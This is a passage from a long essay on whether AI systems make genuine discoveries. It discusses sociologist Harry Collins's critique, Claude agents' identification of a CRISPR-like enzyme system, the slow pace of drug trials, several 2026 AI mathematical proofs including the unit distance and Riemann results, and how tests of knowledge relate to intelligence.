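Zahavy's example weakens the claim that people needed new experiments to get beyond Newton. Einstein built his theory from old facts, and new evidence helped mostly afterwards, by confirming it. Zahavy could still be right about the language models of early 2026, and researchers have begun to test this by training models only on texts from before relativity.

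### Communities of scientists

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, doubts that even a machine with its own laboratory could do all of science. His paper *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026) begins with BACON, a 1980s program that its makers credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws. One of these laws is that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of the length of its year. Mars, for example, is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and its year is 1.881 times as long. The cube of the first number and the square of the second are both about 3.54.

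A program that receives these two columns of numbers can find the law by trying simple combinations. Kepler first had to work out the distances from sightings that Brahe had made on a moving Earth, and decide which disagreements between theory and observation were measurement errors. He gave up one promising theory of Mars because it disagreed with Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, and he trusted Brahe too much to dismiss the difference as an error.

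Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, and that they may find things there that people never could. His examples are Go, mathematical problems, protein folding and molecular biology. He calls molecular biology a "hypernormal" science because its practitioners no longer disagree about what kinds of things exist in their field, and mostly lack the resources to explore them all. In other fields, scientists still have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result.

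This can be hard, as Collins found in his earlier research. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To know whose detectors worked, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, but they had built the detectors to find that out. They argued for years before rejecting Weber's result. The rewards that Silver and Sutton hope to take from the environment would not have helped a machine here, because people disagreed about what the detectors had picked up.

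Collins argues that human intelligence is found in groups and not in single brains. No individual controls how English changes, and people learn it by living among those who speak it. Each science has its own language too, and when its practitioners meet something unforeseen, they have to invent new ways to talk about it. Collins thinks that language models imitate fluent speakers well because they have so much text from these groups, but that they can't make a genuine scientific discovery because they don't take part in the groups' work.

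A language model can easily invent a word. The word becomes part of a science only if other people find it useful, but the same is true of a word invented by a graduate student. Chemists had to adopt Kekulé's ring before they could spend years working on it, but Kekulé still thought of it. Collins therefore gives good reasons to believe that a community must accept a new idea before it becomes part of a science, but weaker reasons to believe that a machine couldn't propose one.

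Collins could answer that an outsider wouldn't know which problems need a new word. Much of what scientists know about their instruments and each other's reliability is never published, so a model that has only read their papers lacks it. But this objection becomes weaker as models take part in laboratory discussions and see experiments fail. Collins thinks that people absorb a group's knowledge by immersion, and he gives no obvious reason why a machine that behaved like a member couldn't do so. He even says he would be satisfied with a perfect mimic.

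Collins's distinction would be more useful if we could tell in advance whether a field is closed. Otherwise, a critic can respond to any discovery by a machine by saying that the field must have been closed. This objection is weaker for molecular biology, because Collins had published the idea of hypernormal science by 2023, well before the case that tested it.

### The enzyme system found by Claude agents

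On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had opened a molecular biology laboratory and that its AI had made a first discovery there. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

The discovery involves reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses. In the DNA of some large viruses that infect bacteria, the AI found a gene for such an enzyme next to a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats. Each unit of the array is about 200 DNA letters long. The array resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, which also contains a series of repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the new family ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases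 with tandem repeat arrays*.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how Anthropic's team asked AI agents to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The agents, running the model Claude Mythos 5, worked for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They recovered about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

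ART came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Yoon and colleagues consider this the most important part of the result. Ordinary software for searching such databases sorts its finds by features that programmers chose beforehand, so it misses other kinds of oddities unless an expert happens to look. This is a better answer to Patel than the co-scientist was, because although people had chosen the enzyme family, nobody had told the agents to look for repeats.

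People ran the laboratory experiments. Anthropic's scientists found that cells make a set of separate short RNAs from the array. These RNAs made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection in data another group had already published. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and they don't know what the system does.

The agents made their part of the discovery using only the human record, because people had already sequenced the DNA and stored the results. To that extent, ART supports the second answer, that the record holds more than anyone has drawn from it. The fourth answer applies to what is still unknown. Reading has not yet revealed what the system is for, and finding out will probably take more experiments on living cells.

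Biologists soon objected to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the coverage, attributes it to the biologist Lucas Harrington. He wanted a high standard now, so that people would appreciate it when an AI found a new biological mechanism.

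The history of CRISPR supports him, because most of the work came after researchers noticed its strange repeats. Japanese researchers reported the repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that the system protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and scientists didn't turn it into a tool for cutting chosen DNA until 2012. Still, that work depended on someone noticing the repeats, and most strange repeats don't lead to anything like CRISPR. MIT Technology Review takes the middle position that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot.

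A second dispute is about who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it. He had worked on the system for four years, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude, and that he wondered whether the model had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

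These are separate accusations. If Mestre's team found ART first but Claude learned nothing from them, the find was new to the agents but not new in history, a distinction Boden makes. The agents would still have done in a day something specialists considered worth years of study. If Claude had learned from Mestre's chats, the find would show very little about its abilities. The agents' records show that one of them examined the raw DNA before it searched the literature. That fits an independent find, though a model can also look harder at a place it has learned is interesting. Outsiders can't check what was in the training data.

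How much credit the AI deserves depends partly on how we use words. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, calls the work a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own, though a critic could reply that people chose the goal. *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (4gravitons, 2025), a post on a physics blog, argues that if someone told an AI to do good physics and it came up with hypotheses that person had never considered, it would be strange to give the person all the credit. Doctoral students likewise get credit for their discoveries even when their supervisors chose the topic.

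Others would deny the machine credit because it doesn't understand what it found. The philosophers Duede and Friedman reject this requirement in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, arguing that discovery doesn't depend on distinctive mental capacities such as awareness of one's own thinking. Even on their view, credit depends on which discovery people mean. Claude's agents have a fair claim to have found ART, subject to Mestre's claim, but nobody has yet discovered its function.

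### The pace of physical trials

AI can now propose ideas much faster than people can test them. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that generating so many hypotheses could even hold science back unless scientists can reliably check them at the same scale. Anthropic's agents reduced the problem by reviewing each other's work, so the company's scientists had 19 reports to read instead of thousands. But agents can't establish what an enzyme does in a cell just by reviewing each other's work.

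Some laboratory tests are fairly quick. Anthropic has also used Claude to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. Two outside firms made and tested the designs, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that this step still takes weeks, whatever software is used for the design. Across the field, 10% to 15% of designs typically work, so a laboratory has to test seven to ten for each success. Better design software reduces the number of failures but doesn't speed up the remaining tests.

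Tests on people take far longer. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. The company then had to test the drug in animals and healthy volunteers before trying it on patients.

In a later trial, 71 patients took either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 who took the highest single dose, and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This was encouraging, but groups of that size can differ by chance, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years. Insilico therefore needed a larger, longer Phase 3 trial, and gave the drug to the first patient on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects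 approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

The project would then have taken ten or eleven years from the start of the search to approval. If AI had done the first 18 months of work in an afternoon, patients would have gotten the drug about a seventh sooner. AI could save more time by predicting which drugs will fail, since roughly nine in ten that enter human trials never reach the market. But to predict this well, it would need to learn from the results of past trials, including the failures that companies often don't publish.

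## Do AI's mathematical results contain new ideas?

Software can check a suitably written mathematical proof in a day or less, so an AI that fails can try again almost at once. A drug trial, by contrast, can take years. In 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their proofs are correct, but people disagree about whether the systems only combined ideas that mathematicians already had or came up with concepts of their own.

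### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots can be exactly one inch apart if n dots are drawn on a sheet of paper. In a square grid with one-inch spacing, most dots have four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. Erdős found a way to get more pairs out of a grid, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. If he was right, the count stays below n^1.01 for large enough n, and the same is true for every other fixed power above 1.

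In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

The proof starts from the same idea as Erdős's grid. The point 8 steps across and 1 step up and the point 7 across and 4 up are both at distance √65 from the starting dot, because 8² + 1² and 7² + 4² both equal 65. Counting every direction, a dot well inside the grid has 16 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one inch gives each of these dots 16 neighbours instead of four.

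The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each new prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1105 gives 32. But a step of length √1105 is more than 33 grid squares long, so the grid needs thousands of dots before most of them have all 32 neighbours. Each further doubling needs a larger prime and a larger grid, so the number of neighbours keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

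Number theorists explain the doubling by treating each dot as a complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are mirror images, and each such pair doubles the number of choices because either factor can be picked. Dividing one by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is at distance exactly 1 from zero.

Complex numbers with fractional coordinates form one of the simplest number fields, which are systems in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Describing a number in this field takes two fractions, a and b, but other fields take more. In a suitable field that takes 2d fractions, a single prime can split into d mirror-image pairs, which gives 2^d ways of picking one from each pair. Some choices don't lead to a usable number, so the proof needs enough primes to make up for the losses. Erdős kept one field and used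 larger and larger primes, whereas the AI's proof keeps a fixed set of primes and uses larger and larger fields. The members of these fields are still complex numbers, so they can be drawn as dots on the page.

Larger fields also need more dots. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the construction uses n = 1,000^d dots and gives each dot 2^d neighbours. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each dot has about n^0.1 neighbours. The number of pairs is then roughly n^1.1, so the conjecture is false.

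This would fail if the number of dots grew much faster than the number of neighbours. A field's root discriminant roughly measures how thinly its whole numbers are spread. The number of unit distances falls as this measure rises, and in most families of fields the measure rises with the size of the field. But in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that certain towers of fields, in which each field contains the one before, go on forever while the measure stays below a fixed limit. The AI's proof takes its dots from such a tower.

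The tower was therefore more than 60 years old. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) shortened the proof and traced its sources. They say that looking for counterexamples in number fields was not altogether new, and that others had already counted numbers at distance 1 from zero in a fixed field. The new part was to let the field grow along an infinite tower and use the result to place dots on a plane.

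That combines existing ideas, though from areas that are far apart. Belief may have held people back as much as that distance did. Few people would spend a year building a counterexample to a conjecture they believe, and Alon and colleagues write that perhaps most experts thought this one was true.

Specialists were impressed anyway. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) built on the solution the same month.

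A second system later reached much the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the problem without internet access. The agents passed on their partial results and failed attempts over 15 rounds and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. If models from two companies can find the same connection, it was probably easier to reach from existing work than 80 years of failure suggested. However, the people who set up the run already knew that the conjecture was false, so it was not a blind repeat.

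### Zeros of the zeta function

Several of the year's other results are about prime numbers. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians can predict roughly how many there are up to any point. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates describes the hypothesis as the claim that the true distribution of primes never strays too far from what people expect.

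Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s can be a complex number. The values of s that make the function zero, called its zeros, determine how far the primes stray. Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros, apart from some that mathematicians understand completely, have a real part of exactly ½. On a map of the complex numbers, the points with a real part of ½ form a vertical line called the critical line.

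Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros are on this line. That month Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. The first 650 ideas all failed, and Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which checked ideas against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

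The proof combines two lines of published work. The first began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros that relied on the hypothesis being true. Recent papers by Aryan, and then by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, removed that assumption. The second is a 2000 paper by Bombieri. Using these, Claude set up a calculation in which zeros on the line count as positive and zeros off it as negative, then found a lower bound for the positive part without identifying the zeros one by one.

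A simple inequality shows how that is possible. Suppose some unknown numbers have a positive sum S, and their squares add up to Q. Then at least S²/Q of the numbers are positive, so someone who can work out only these two totals still learns something about how many are positive. For 3, 2, 2 and −1, S is 6 and Q is 18, so at least two must be positive, and in fact three are.

Anthropic describes the result as a combination of earlier work. But James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem had needed "a new real idea", and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. Both descriptions can be right. The ingredients had already been published, and Claude made them work by handling the positive and negative parts together, when separating them might have seemed safer. Mathematicians would normally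 call that an idea. It is still a much smaller change than Kekulé's ring, since nobody has to drop a basic assumption to follow it.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT took the result as evidence that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". Claude did choose its own target after failing at the one Sumner gave it, but the new target was a famous number that specialists had been trying to raise for decades. Claude showed good judgement about which known question it could answer, but it did not come up with the question itself.

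Maynard also warned that these approaches offered no way to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even a figure of 100% would not prove it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would make up 0% of the total.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's reporting as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

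Mathematicians had known since the 1890s that the zeros in question have real parts between 0 and 1, but they could not rule out zeros with real parts closer and closer to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that the real parts never exceed some fixed number θ less than 1. The full hypothesis says that θ is ½. The error in predicting the number of primes up to x is then at most roughly x^θ, so a smaller θ means a better prediction.

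Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the weaker statement already gives the vast majority of the consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the proof AI's most significant achievement in mathematics up to then, "by quite a margin".

Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it uses and had spent time working through the proof.

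The proof is the best evidence so far of how ambitious a result can be without new concepts. It also shows that a result's significance is distinct from its conceptual novelty. When it appeared, it was the most significant proof an AI had produced, yet specialists who understood it found less conceptual novelty in it than Maynard had seen in the August result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and it also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof, but no ordinary paper.

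The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people had compiled the code by the time of the certification. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

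A person contributed far more here than in the earlier cases. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the human guiding the AI. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He says he chose the strategy, which was to adapt an argument from a simpler setting to ordinary primes.

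In the simpler setting, called function fields, polynomials take the place of whole numbers. André Weil proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis there in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary method. To show that only a few points have some property, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, so there are at most 100 points. The method is powerful because it makes each point a repeated root, which lowers this limit. If every point is a root five times over, as 2 is for (x − 2)⁵, there are at most 20.

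Mathematicians find repeated roots by differentiating, but nobody can differentiate a whole number in the usual sense. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repetition. Theta lifts are an established way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which grows without limit as X increases. Alpöge picked this suggestion as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

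He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that Claude, not he, was the expert in some parts of the proof. He also gives some credit to OpenAI, because he had recognised one of its published AI-generated arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated roots. Claude then helped him take that argument further.

This account comes from one man, who wrote it in a hurry and works for the company that makes Claude. Other specialists have found it hard to follow. One told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

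Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof quickly, and within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, had cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Explaining it in ordinary mathematics is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers, but it only reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright.

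According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), another account, by Jimmie Adriazola, is 73 pages long and lists the steps that are assumed without proof. So mathematicians can now read an outline of the argument and see which inequality it depends on, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the proof of that inequality. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean.

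It is therefore too early to say how new the ideas are. Torres reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like a very large synthesis. But the method also seems to work elsewhere. Within ten days a company called Axiom had extended it to whole families of number fields, although its version still takes three published theorems as given. New concepts usually prove their value by solving problems they weren't made for. The long chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for a new concept in any of these proofs, and if it becomes a standard tool, people will have to decide how much of it was Claude's.

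The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not call this a proof. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and they hold that the AI proofs have done none of this. That is too sweeping, since nine mathematicians rewrote the unit distance proof in a short form that others can read, and specialists have worked through the quasi-Riemann proof. The philosophers' definition is also about what we should call a proof, and whether an argument's ideas are new does not depend on anyone having understood them. But they have a point about evidence, because nobody can judge whether an idea is new until someone has extracted it from the code.

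Other results raise the same difficulty. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The release started a heated dispute over how much people and AI had each contributed. In November OpenAI proved that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected n². That minimum applies to every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so a system could not have established it by trying methods one after another.

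On 4 December OpenAI claimed to have disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Topologists have hardly had time to read the six papers, let alone decide which ideas are new.

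### How far combination reaches

Specialists have understood three of these proofs well enough to say where the ideas came from, and all three rely heavily on combining existing work. This means that experts had underestimated what such combinations could do, though one could also find the reliance on existing work disappointing. They did so most plainly with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, having inferred from many failures that the known tools were not enough.

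That inference was weaker than it looked. Suppose that number theory has 200 standard techniques and that a proof needs four of them. There are about 65 million ways to choose four, not counting the different ways to fit them together. Very few people know even half of the techniques well, so the experts had tried only a tiny sample of the combinations, and those were rather similar. A model that can use all 200 can try more combinations, and a verifier can reject the proofs that fail.

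So a problem's fame is weak evidence that solving it takes a conceptual leap. This supports the view that there is still a great deal to find in the record, but it also undercuts the argument that AI must be original because it has solved famous problems. Franceschelli and Musolesi claim that systems built on language models can explore a space of ideas but not transform it. The three proofs that specialists understand do not refute this claim, though the Riemann proof still could.

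People who doubt that AI has shown real mathematical creativity also point out that, unlike mathematicians, it has not chosen which questions are worth asking or built theories, which are sets of definitions that make many problems easier at once. Humans posed every famous problem in this section. In September, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could now solve major problems. But they called solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and said that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

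Elliptic curves show the difference between getting a better answer and understanding a subject. These are curves with equations such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for points on them whose coordinates are fractions. The line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to produce all the others. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks can be as large as we like, and answering that would probably take a theory, because finding more record-breaking curves can't settle it.

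The doubters are right about the results so far, but their evidence is weaker on what AI could do, because companies have mostly used their systems on problems with definite answers. Software can check a proof and reward a valid one, but it can't check whether a definition will be useful in twenty years. Training against verifiers should therefore improve AI's problem solving much faster than its theory building, and few people have tried to bring out whatever talent AI may have for building theories.

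The Riemann proof may be a better test. Alpöge thinks mathematicians don't yet have the right concepts. According to McBurnett, Alpöge takes any serious difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, there should be definitions that make the proof short and natural. People and AI systems are both looking for them, and the test is which of them finds good ones.

### The same standard for people

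Most human mathematics would fail a test that required new concepts. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before, and mathematicians rightly celebrated it. But Zhang started from a method by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım and strengthened part of it with techniques that others had developed in the 1980s. If an AI had produced the same proof, a critic could easily have called it a synthesis of well-known ideas.

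Mathematicians also do not divide the credit for a proof among everyone whose theorems it uses. Gowers applied this standard to the unit distance result. He wrote that OpenAI's model had "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but nobody had credited the solution to a human, and he thought nobody should. By the standards mathematicians apply to each other, at least the unit distance proof and the August result contain new ideas.

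A few people have met a higher standard for new ideas. Around 1830 Évariste Galois began studying the symmetries among the solutions of equations instead of asking how to solve particular ones. His work showed why some equations have no formula for their solutions, and it eventually changed much of algebra. In the 1950s and 1960s Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry on new definitions, partly to prove some of André Weil's conjectures, and Pierre Deligne completed that proof in 1974. Nobody has yet shown that an AI has done anything comparable. Nearly all professional mathematicians would also fail this test, so failing it doesn't mean an AI is worse at mathematics than they are.

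Finding out who has passed can also take a long time. In 1831 Siméon-Denis Poisson, who refereed Galois's work for the Paris Academy, reported that the argument was not clear or developed enough for him to judge. Galois died the next year, aged 20. His main papers were not published until 1846, and mathematicians took several more decades to make his ideas a normal part of algebra. The first of the AI proofs described here is less than seven months old.

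## What tests of knowledge say about intelligence

An open problem is an unusual test for an AI because nobody knows the answer yet. When companies release a new model, they mostly report its scores on breadth tests, which count how many questions with known answers the model gets right across many fields. An AI that knew everything humans know ought to do very well on these tests. Whether that would make it intelligent depends partly on what "intelligent" means, which psychologists were arguing about long before there were machines to test.

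### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that people have two kinds of general intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about something unfamiliar, such as which shape completes a pattern. Crystallised intelligence is what a person has kept from earlier learning, including vocabulary, general knowledge and practised methods such as long division. The two change differently with age, so a typical 65-year-old does worse than a typical 25-year-old on pattern tests but better on vocabulary tests.

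Among people of the same age, those who do well on tests of reasoning also tend to do well on tests of knowledge. Cattell explained this by arguing that people build up knowledge by applying their fluid intelligence to whatever they come across, so better reasoners learn more from the same lessons. For example, people learn many words by working out their meaning from context, so a vocabulary test is also a rough measure of how well they have done this. Good health and good schools probably also improve scores on both kinds of test.

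We can therefore learn something about people's reasoning from a test of knowledge, provided that everyone who takes it has had similar chances to learn. Suppose one girl learns five new words from every book she reads and another learns ten. After 100 books each, they know 500 and 1,000 new words, and a vocabulary test ranks them correctly. A machine that learned one word from every thousand books would learn far more slowly than either girl, but after 100 million books it would know 100,000 words and outscore them both.

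Language models are in much the same position as that machine. A 20-year-old may have heard and read a few hundred million words, while Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. A model that scores high on a knowledge test may still reason well, but the usual grounds for inferring this from the score don't apply.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

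François Chollet built a definition around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks went beyond that practice. If we leave out the averages over tasks and ways of teaching, his formula has the form

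generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that a learner could not have got from the practice material alone. It is zero if the test repeats the practice material. The denominator adds the relevant information the system started with to what it gained while learning.

Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game and both end up winning 60% of their games against the same opponent, one after playing 20 rounds and the other after 2,000. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first player would score far higher on Chollet's measure. If she had already spent ten years playing a game with nearly the same rules, however, most of her skill would have come from that experience, and the second player could score higher.

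AlphaGo Zero played far more games in three days than any professional could in a lifetime. By this definition, the program may have been less intelligent than a professional, even though it was a much better player. It did start with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, which counts in its favour.

Nobody can calculate this ratio for a language model. Chollet defined its parts using Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Even a rough estimate would require knowing how much of a solution was already present, in some form, in trillions of tokens of training text.

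The formula also counts knowledge only against a learner. Someone who speaks Spanish and Italian can learn Portuguese in a few months, and Chollet's measure would discount much of that speed. The discount is reasonable for comparing two minds, but the source of the speed matters less for predicting whether a system will go on improving, because the system will still have its knowledge when it works on the next problem.

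### Knowledge as a part of intelligence

Knowledge can make up for weak skills. In 1988 the psychologists Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie had schoolchildren read an account of part of a baseball game. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball understood and remembered more of it than good readers who knew little. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the same of machines, arguing that the more a learner knows, the faster it learns.

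Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count knowledge as one of ten abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from a theory that grew out of Cattell's work. General knowledge is worth 10% of the total score, the same as mathematics, reasoning on the spot or storing new long-term memories.

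"A Definition of AGI" scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, which came out two years later, at 57%. On general knowledge they got 8 and 9 of the 10 available points, so only one of the 30 points between them came from knowing more. Both models got zero for storing new memories. Giving each ability equal weight is a convention, and it probably misleads here, since a system that can't remember what it did last week is at a disadvantage in almost everything else.

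Thomas Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model* (2025), argues that even a perfect exam record would be little evidence of an ability to make discoveries, and uses himself as an example. Wolf, who co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, was a straight-A student who could often predict what his teachers would ask. When he began a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that was not already in a book, apart from useless variations on known theories. He thinks breakthroughs come from people who ask whether everyone else is wrong, as Copernicus did, and that Einstein was not just a better version of the best student in the class.

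One man's career is enough to show that a person can excel at exams without being original. Wolf also suspects that excelling at exams hinders originality, but the same career doesn't show that. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the polytechnic in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than most candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics.

Wolf also wrote that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That claim is now out of date, because the unit distance proof used towers of number fields to place dots on a plane. He predicted that AI would soon find proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. He said he would not count them, because a proof answers a question that somebody has already set, whereas in Go he would count inventing the game.

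### Exams with known answers

The breadth test that developers quoted most in the early 2020s was MMLU, which Hendrycks and other colleagues published in 2020. It has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from primary-school arithmetic to professional law. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. With four options to choose from, blind guessing gives 25%, so a model that guessed whenever it didn't know would have known about a quarter of the answers:

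(43.9 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 25%

Leading models scored above 90% on the test by 2024, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which left little room for improvement. That year, Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated from a sample that 6.5% of the questions contained errors, so a model would have to repeat the answer key's mistakes to get a perfect score.

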